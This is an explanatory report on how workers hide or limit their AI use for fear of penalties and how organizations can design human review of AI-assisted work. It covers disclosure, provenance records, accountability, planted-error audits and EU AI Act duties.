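Workers may use AI less if they expect a penalty for it. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online job market, in July 2025. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each choice, the worker saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch to it if it was different. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

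An HR specialist would score the workers, and 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay. In one group, the specialist would see only how often each worker's final answers were correct. In the others, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew what the specialist would see and that the scores should reflect only each worker's likely accuracy on the same AI-assisted task.

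| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, out of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The watched workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to reject, either. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the other group's results, that group's gains from AI fell to almost exactly the watched workers' level.

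Almog explains the choice with a simple model. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in her first answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. If nobody sees her switch, she should do so whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she expects each switch to cost her *λ*, measured in correct answers, she should switch only when

*p < κ − λ*

With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.10, she keeps every answer she is more than 75% sure of. When she is between 75% and 85% sure, she would be right more often if she switched.

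The workers' fears matched how they judged one another. Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers to score profiles of others, and paid them more if they were paired with an accurate colleague. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Under this scoring, it would be sensible for a worker to keep her own answer whenever she was more than 49% sure of it. Yet heavy AI use was little reason to mark a worker down in this task. No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, and about three quarters of those whose AI use was hidden would have done at least as well by accepting every recommendation.

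Almog tried to calm the fear by telling some workers that the HR specialist already knew about their good records. This didn't change their behaviour, and some said it had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. The effect was also similar whether workers had done many jobs on the platform or few. But this comparison covers only the workers' experience, so it isn't evidence of whether experienced evaluators are more lenient.

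Workers could also choose a compliment for their public profile. When they expected the profile to show whether they had used more AI than average, the share who chose "You have confidence in your own judgment" rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. Almog then let them object to publishing the information about their AI use. About 30% objected, so he left it out for everyone.

### What a missing disclosure comes to mean

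Almog's workers couldn't hide their AI use from the specialist, so they used less of it. An employee writing a report unobserved can use as much AI as she likes without mentioning it. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Reif began her research after employees at several organizations told her they hesitated to use AI because of how colleagues might react, and surveys had suggested that people hide their use. Almog cites a 2025 study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use in a university survey, where little was at stake.

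Readers say they want to be told. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a short message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, then told them who had written it. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40. Asked how they would view a text if its author disclosed AI help, they averaged 4.17, where 4 is neutral. But their trust in JT depended on what they had learned:

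| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people ask for honesty and then punish it, but their results for work email are milder than the name suggests. Getting AI help with an email didn't reduce trust in JT by a statistically significant amount, so participants who expected to be neutral were about right. Trust fell sharply only when AI had written the whole email. Those participants were also told that JT had provided no "assistance or oversight", which is a good reason to trust a message less. Participants learned all this from the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would respond if JT admitted using AI.

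Employees may not know what reaction to expect if they disclose AI use. Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers found that workers who mistrust their organization are less open about using AI, according to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* Disclosure can also have practical drawbacks, since people are less inclined to help colleagues who work with AI, according to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026).

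People lose more trust when they are caught hiding AI use than when they admit it, but they may never be caught. In an invented example, an employee loses 10 points of her manager's trust if she admits using AI, and 25 if she hides it and is caught. She loses less trust on average by hiding it if the chance of being caught is below 40%. Machine learning specialists did no better than chance at guessing how much of an abstract was written by AI, so an employee may reasonably think the risk is low.

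As more people make this choice, a report without a disclosure becomes harder to interpret. Suppose *a* is the share of reports made with AI and *d* is the share of AI users who disclose it, while nobody claims AI help they didn't have. The share of undisclosed reports that are in fact AI-assisted is

*a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)*

If 80% of reports are AI-assisted and 90% of those carry a disclosure, only 29% of the reports without one are AI-assisted. That share rises to 67% if half of the AI-assisted reports carry a disclosure, and to 78% if one in ten does. At 78%, a reader learns almost nothing from a missing disclosure, since she would have guessed 80% without any disclosure rule.

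Employees who did the work without AI also lose out, because they can't prove it. Those who disclose using AI stand out, even though most of their colleagues used it too. If readers judge them more harshly for standing out, even fewer employees will disclose next time. Researchers have studied parts of this loop separately, but nobody has followed a workplace through all of it.

The heat pump specialist can still check the market size, but the department head can't. If he takes a missing disclosure as a sign that the employee did the research herself, he will trust the figure for the wrong reason.

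### When a penalty is reasonable

Marking someone down for using AI can be fair rather than prejudiced. If people who use AI check their work less, a reader who can't inspect it should take that into account. Some users doubt their own output. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by the human resources association SHRM, 41% of workers reported using AI at work, and 44% of those identified their output as "AI slop". But this doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, and some may have meant much more of their output than others.

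Bonuses in the game that Meyers and colleagues used depended on whether each report was honest, so it should be possible to test exactly whether managers were right to check AI users. Suppose that 80% of the workers who wrote their own posts reported their time honestly, but only 50% of those who used AI did. A manager would be right to check the AI users, because she would earn $1.00 by checking them and an average of $0.75 by relying on them. If 75% of the AI users were honest, relying on them would earn her an average of $1.13, so checking them would be a mistake even though AI use still predicted exaggeration.

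The equivalent test in ordinary work is to compare evaluators' ratings with what later turns out to be true. Researchers could collect reports on similar tasks, record how each was made, and have specialists count the errors without knowing which reports involved AI. If AI-assisted reports contain 10% more errors and managers expect 50% more, only part of the penalty is reasonable. The answer will vary with the task and become outdated as AI systems improve.

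Another test is whether the penalty disappears when evaluators have better evidence. Someone who treats AI use only as a sign of carelessness should mostly ignore it once she knows how good the work is. Almog's workers knew each other's accuracy and still subtracted points for AI use, even though their own pay depended on choosing accurate colleagues. That looks more like dislike or a mistaken belief about who performs well. In *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. Some discount makes sense there, because AI might have supplied the skill. But the penalty was larger for women and older workers, which would be justified only if AI use revealed more about their competence than about other people's.

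The effect of company policy is harder to interpret. Meyers and colleagues found a weaker penalty where employers encourage AI use. Supervisors may be reasoning soundly, since careful employees at these companies use AI along with careless ones, and AI use is therefore weaker evidence about the person. But it is also possible that supervisors are prejudiced against AI users and that official approval reduces the prejudice.

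A penalty that is accurate for AI users in general can be wrong for those who disclose their use. Suppose that 50 careful employees and 50 careless ones each write a report with AI, and that 90% of the careful employees' reports are sound, compared with 40% of the others'. Overall, 65% are sound. If 40 of the careful employees disclose their AI use but only 10 of the careless ones do, 80% of the disclosed reports are sound, compared with 50% of the rest. A manager who expects 65% of disclosed reports to be sound will underrate the employees who disclose. The reverse could happen if careful employees think AI's contribution is too small to mention, so researchers would need to compare the quality of disclosed and undisclosed AI-assisted work.

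## How should oversight of AI-assisted work be designed for reviewers of different expertise?

A reviewer who knows that AI was used in a report still doesn't know which claims to check. An organization can help her by choosing what records to keep, what signatures to ask for and how to divide up the reading. Researchers have tested several such measures but have rarely compared experts with novices, so most advice about adapting these measures to a reviewer's expertise is inference.

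### Make claims cheaper to check

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, compared 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car or looking up medical information. They were interested in AI systems that users see as representing an organization, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's internal help tool. They distinguish skepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (using it). A person can doubt an answer, look it up, still miss the error and rely on the answer. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification.

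For designers, the most useful distinction Blanchard and colleagues draw is between explanations and sources. In an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people relied more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on its wrong answers when it cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

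Linking each claim to the exact page or table behind it can save reviewers a lot of time. In the earlier example, a reviewer with an hour could check only 15 of a report's 100 claims. If the links cut each check from four minutes to one, she could check 60, and her chance of reaching the one wrong claim would rise from 15% to 60%. Sixty references at the end of the report look just as thorough but save her very little time.

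A reviewer can find a claim without recognizing the error in it. In the heat pump report, both revenue figures may match their sources, because the mistake was to add them together. A provenance record should therefore include the calculation as well as the sources. The specialist would see the double counting at once, but the junior analyst could confirm both figures and still miss it. This difference between readers is an inference, since Blanchard and colleagues found little research on how users' own knowledge and confidence affect their checking.

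Warnings also work better when they are specific. The review describes a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on whether medical students took diagnostic advice. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, and those people got better at spotting its errors in three kinds of task. A note beside the market size saying that AI often counts revenue twice should help more than a general disclaimer on the cover, provided someone updates the note when the AI system changes.

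### Separate generated claims from checked ones

Rahman and colleagues asked code reviewers which two items would most help them before a review. For AI-authored changes, 35.6% chose a summary of what AI had generated and what a person had edited, compared with 11.7% for human-authored changes. Such a summary may not show what the person checked, because someone can edit a sentence without checking the number in it. Some respondents asked for more than a summary, such as confirmation that a person had run the generated examples.

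Rahman and colleagues propose that review tools distinguish tests that AI merely generated from tests whose expected results a person has checked independently. They also suggest short records for routine changes and fuller ones for risky changes, such as those affecting security. They haven't tested these ideas. In the heat pump report, a record of this kind might look like this:

| Claim | How it was made | What a person checked |
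|---|---|---|
| Market size | AI added two revenue figures | Both figures against their sources, but not the method |
| Growth forecast | AI estimate | Nothing |
| Competitor table | AI draft, edited by the employee | Prices, on the companies' websites |

Even a novice can see from this table that nobody has checked the forecast, and a specialist can go straight to the method used to estimate the market size.

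People may think less of a colleague who admits using AI, so it would probably be better for software to create the record automatically for everyone than to rely on people to volunteer it, though this too is an inference.

### Course materials checked by a named tutor

An expert can also check the work before anyone else sees it. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied this in a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. In 2024/25, the lecturer for the macroeconomics half used Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from uploaded documents, to make a podcast, a question-and-answer set and a study guide for each week. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything against the course documents and corrected or regenerated whatever was vague or wrong. Students received the result with her name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

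The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Dang and Nguyen could therefore compare how marks changed in each half between two cohorts of 85 students:

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark out of 50, microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 |
| Average mark out of 50, macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 |
| Marks below 30, microeconomics | 7.1% | 18.8% |
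| Marks below 30, macroeconomics | 23.5% | 10.6% |

The average rose by 0.73 in one half and fell by 1.61 in the other, which gives an estimated benefit of 2.34 marks. This estimate depends on a few very weak students in the earlier cohort. Without the lowest five, it falls to 1.56 and is no longer statistically significant. But the estimated reduction in the share of marks below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class result, is 24.7 percentage points, and it stays near 20 points or above when the researchers remove the lowest-scoring students. About half of this reduction comes from the microeconomics results getting worse.

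About three quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of students. Dang and Nguyen explain this by the *judgement burden*, their term for the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable. Weaker students have the least of both to spare, so they should gain most when a tutor judges the output for them.

The results fit that explanation but don't test it, because no group received the same materials unchecked. Extra podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students even if nobody had checked them. Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics, although the researchers found no clear sign of it.

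In interviews and feedback, 36 students described different reactions to the label. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the graduate teaching assistant. One said the label made him "more critical, not less", while another said she had listened for mistakes until she learned about the check, and then relaxed. Relaxing saves effort if the tutor checks well, but it leaves students exposed to mistakes if the tutor becomes careless and the label stays the same.

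One tutor estimated that she spent about 30 minutes producing and checking each week's set, or 2.5 hours over five weeks, and most of that time went to checking. Her task was fairly contained because she compared the output with a fixed set of course documents, whereas no such set exists for the Polish heat pump market.

### What a signature should attest

Readers can take a signature to mean more than the signer intended, and in Matveev and Matveeva's experiment even the mention of an unnamed editor reassured readers. Signers should therefore state what they checked and against what. The employee could write, "I matched both revenue figures to their sources and confirmed that they don't overlap. I haven't checked the growth forecast." Trying to write that the figures don't overlap might have led her to notice the double counting.

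Different people can sign for different things. The specialist could sign for the market estimate and the department head for the decision to use the report. His seniority lets him take responsibility for that decision, but it doesn't make his signature evidence that the heat pump estimate is right. No experiment has compared separate signatures with a single one, but the idea follows from the code reviewers' preference for someone who can explain a change over just a name.

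Putting an AI system's name on the work is a poor substitute for naming a responsible person. Wiles and colleagues found that in companies with AI on the organization chart, managers caught fewer errors in documents attributed to an "AI employee". Courts and tribunals have also held people and organizations responsible for AI errors. In a Canadian case cited by Blanchard and colleagues, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers who filed citations that AI had invented.

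Signatures also need to be backed by a record of the checking. Dang and Nguyen recommend logging how long each check took and what the checker changed. If a tutor used to make six corrections a week and now makes none, either the AI has improved or she has stopped reading closely. The log alone can't show which, but the drop is a reason to investigate.

### Accountability that makes people think

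Having to answer for a review can make a reviewer more careful or more defensive. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces errors of judgment, has no effect on them or makes them worse. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. If a reviewer knows what her boss thinks, the easiest course is to agree with him. If she has already approved the report, she has a reason to defend her approval. When she doesn't know his view and has no decision to protect, she has to anticipate objections, which means looking for weaknesses herself.

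A department head who praises the report before passing it on for review therefore makes the review less useful, especially if the reviewer is junior to him. He could keep his opinion to himself and tell her beforehand that a second specialist will ask how she checked the report. If an error is found later, someone other than the original reviewer should investigate it. These suggestions apply general findings to AI-assisted work, where nobody has tested them.

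Experiments with older kinds of automation give some support for holding reviewers accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people working with an automated aid made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among participants who were not accountable.

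By contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Perhaps professionals already feel answerable for their work, so extra pressure adds little. If so, formal accountability would change novices' behaviour more than experts', although it can't give novices the knowledge to recognize an error.

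### How much explanation and advice to give

In Lee and colleagues' interviews, expert doctors asked for brief signals and less experienced doctors asked for fuller explanations. Giving each group what it asked for may help the experts more than the others. If explanations make doctors rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones, a long explanation could mislead the less experienced doctors, who are less able to find its flaws.

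A novice probably needs a source she can open, a description of how the AI tends to fail and the name of someone to ask. If she also wants to learn, she could work through an explanation that an expert has checked, as the economics students did. An expert could start with the result, the method and the main uncertainty, and open the rest if she wants it. People should be able to choose between the two versions, because software that infers their expertise from how they write can be wrong. No study has tested this combination on both groups.

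An expert could also record her own view before she sees the AI's answer, so that she doesn't just look for evidence that supports that answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed in 2021 that making people think before they accept an AI suggestion can reduce over-reliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a later experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), which gave 400 people one of three interventions, including a disclaimer and highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high. Each intervention reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

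Another option is to withhold some of the advice, but in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment only the self-rated experts benefited. An AI system could therefore withhold advice more often from experts and let them request it. When the system is likely to be wrong, a novice needs a person to turn to. This is again an inference, because all the advice in that experiment was good.

### Which reports the expert should read

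Experts are scarce, so an organization also has to decide what they read. Suppose 100 reports arrive and 20 are flawed. A generalist can read them all but catches only 40% of the flawed ones. An expert has time for only 50 reports but catches 80% of the flawed ones among them.

| Who reads what | Flawed reports read | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist reads all 100 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
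| Expert reads 50 at random | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Expert reads 50 that include 16 flawed ones | 16 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| As above, and generalist reads the other 50 | 20 | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| Expert reads 50 that include only 6 flawed ones | 6 | 4.8 | 15.2 |

With random selection, the expert is no more useful than the generalist, because her skill only makes up for the reports she doesn't read. If *k* of the 50 reports she reads are flawed, she lets through 20 − 0.8*k* flawed reports. This is fewer than the generalist lets through whenever *k* is above 10, so even modestly good selection helps. Selection can also backfire if flawed reports look more polished and the department sends her the untidy ones, in which case her results may match the last row.

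The table leaves out false alarms. If the generalist flags 20% of the sound reports, he sends back 16 of them along with the 8 flawed ones he catches, and someone has to spend time on all 24.

The harder problem is identifying risky reports without reading them. The submitter's confidence is a poor guide, since in the data-science hiring test it followed people's trust in AI rather than the quality of their work. The harm a mistake could do and the kind of claim are easier to judge. The specialist could write a rule once, such as "send me any market total that combines several sources", and a junior employee could apply it every week.

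Her rule may be wrong, though. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that tested whether people scrutinize AI answers more on subjects where errors are likely, and they cite evidence that even experts may struggle to predict where AI will perform poorly. The expert should therefore also read a few of the reports that the rule sends elsewhere. In the third row of the table, 4 of the 50 reports she doesn't read are flawed. If she picks five at random, she has only a 35% chance of picking a flawed one. But over ten similar batches she would read 50 of these reports and could expect to catch about three flawed ones, from which she could learn what the rule misses.

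### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The catch rates of 40% and 80% are invented, but an organization could measure its own by planting known errors in some reports before review. Researchers have long used this method. In a 1990s study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 undergraduates monitored a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The researchers set the aid to miss six of the 100 events and give wrong instructions on six others.

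Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that their other instruments were always accurate. Yet they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.67, compared with 83.68 without the aid), so their total score alone would not have shown the problem that the planted failures revealed.

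Asking the students how much they trusted the aid wouldn't have revealed their overreliance either, because they underrated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

In an office, planted errors can also show how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, or 40%, and finds 8 real ones in the same reports. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, then

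*real errors in total ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors caught = 8 / 0.40 = 20*

and about 12 real errors remain. If the planted errors are easier to find, this estimate is too low. The best source of realistic errors is therefore a collection of mistakes that AI made in the organization's earlier work, such as the double-counted revenue.

Twenty errors are too few to judge one reviewer. A reviewer who catches 8 of them could have a true catch rate from 19% to 64% (a 95% confidence interval). If the reviewer catches 80 out of 200, the range narrows to 33–47%. Small teams could pool results over several months or across reviewers with similar expertise.

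It would also help to record catch rates separately for each kind of error. A junior analyst may catch most of the dead references but almost none of the flawed methods. The experts in Ma and colleagues' study recognized some weak methods but missed every mismatch between the text and the code, so a less senior colleague with clear instructions to compare the two might be a useful second reader. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the reports are sent out. Reviewers should know that the tests happen but not when, because people who expect an error in a particular report will read it more carefully than usual.

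### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These organizations must also monitor the systems and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which, according to National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply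 by 2 August 2030.

A system that ranks job applicants would fall under these rules, but the heat pump report probably would not, because a market analysis written with a chatbot would not normally count as high-risk. Under a weaker duty that already covers AI users more widely, organizations must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since the 2026 amendment they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

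Article 26 lists competence and authority separately, which is useful because a reviewer can have expertise without seniority, or the reverse. A junior specialist may recognize that a system is ranking applicants badly but have no power to stop it, while her director has that power but doesn't see the problem. The article doesn't specify how much subject knowledge counts as competence, and it lets organizations decide how to arrange their staff. They could give the specialist the right to suspend the system, or require the director to act on the specialist's objection.

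### Cost, box-ticking and work that nobody can judge

Checking may take more time than the work is worth. The tutor's single check served every student, so its 2.5 hours came to about 1.8 minutes per student, and would have come to half a minute each in a class of 300. Checking all 100 claims in the heat pump report at four minutes each would take almost seven hours, for perhaps three readers.

Whether an expert reviewer is worth paying for depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose each report takes an hour to read, at $100 for the expert and $40 for the generalist. The expert's 50 reports cost $5,000 and the generalist's 100 cost $4,000. With good selection, the expert stops 4.8 more flawed reports for the extra $1,000, or about $208 each. That expense is easier to justify if a flawed report would lead to a bad investment than if nobody would act on it. The organization also has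 to schedule and pay for the reviewers' hours. Dang and Nguyen warn that universities could push the checking into the unpaid time of teaching assistants on insecure contracts.

Oversight can also turn into paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that when firms have to document human oversight, they tend to point to an organization chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is in charge, but not whether that person understands the system or has time to review it. Signatures and logs can also become formalities. Careful review is harder to fake when errors are planted in the work, because this measures what reviewers catch. But reviewers may learn to look for familiar planted errors and neglect the rest of the report, so the errors have to change.

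The most difficult case is work that no available expert can judge, where better routing doesn't help much. If the expert in the example caught only 20% of flawed reports, she would let through 16.8 of the 20 even with good selection, more than the generalist did. Planted errors would also help less, because people can only plant mistakes they can think of. An organization in that position may also struggle to show that its overseers have the "necessary competence" the AI Act will require.

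When nobody at a company can follow an AI system's method, the company can still check parts of the work and limit what depends on the rest. If the system forecasts heat pump sales, for example, a specialist can confirm the input data and compare the forecast with actual sales each quarter. Until the company has a record of these comparisons, it could use the forecast to order three months' stock but not to decide whether to build a factory.
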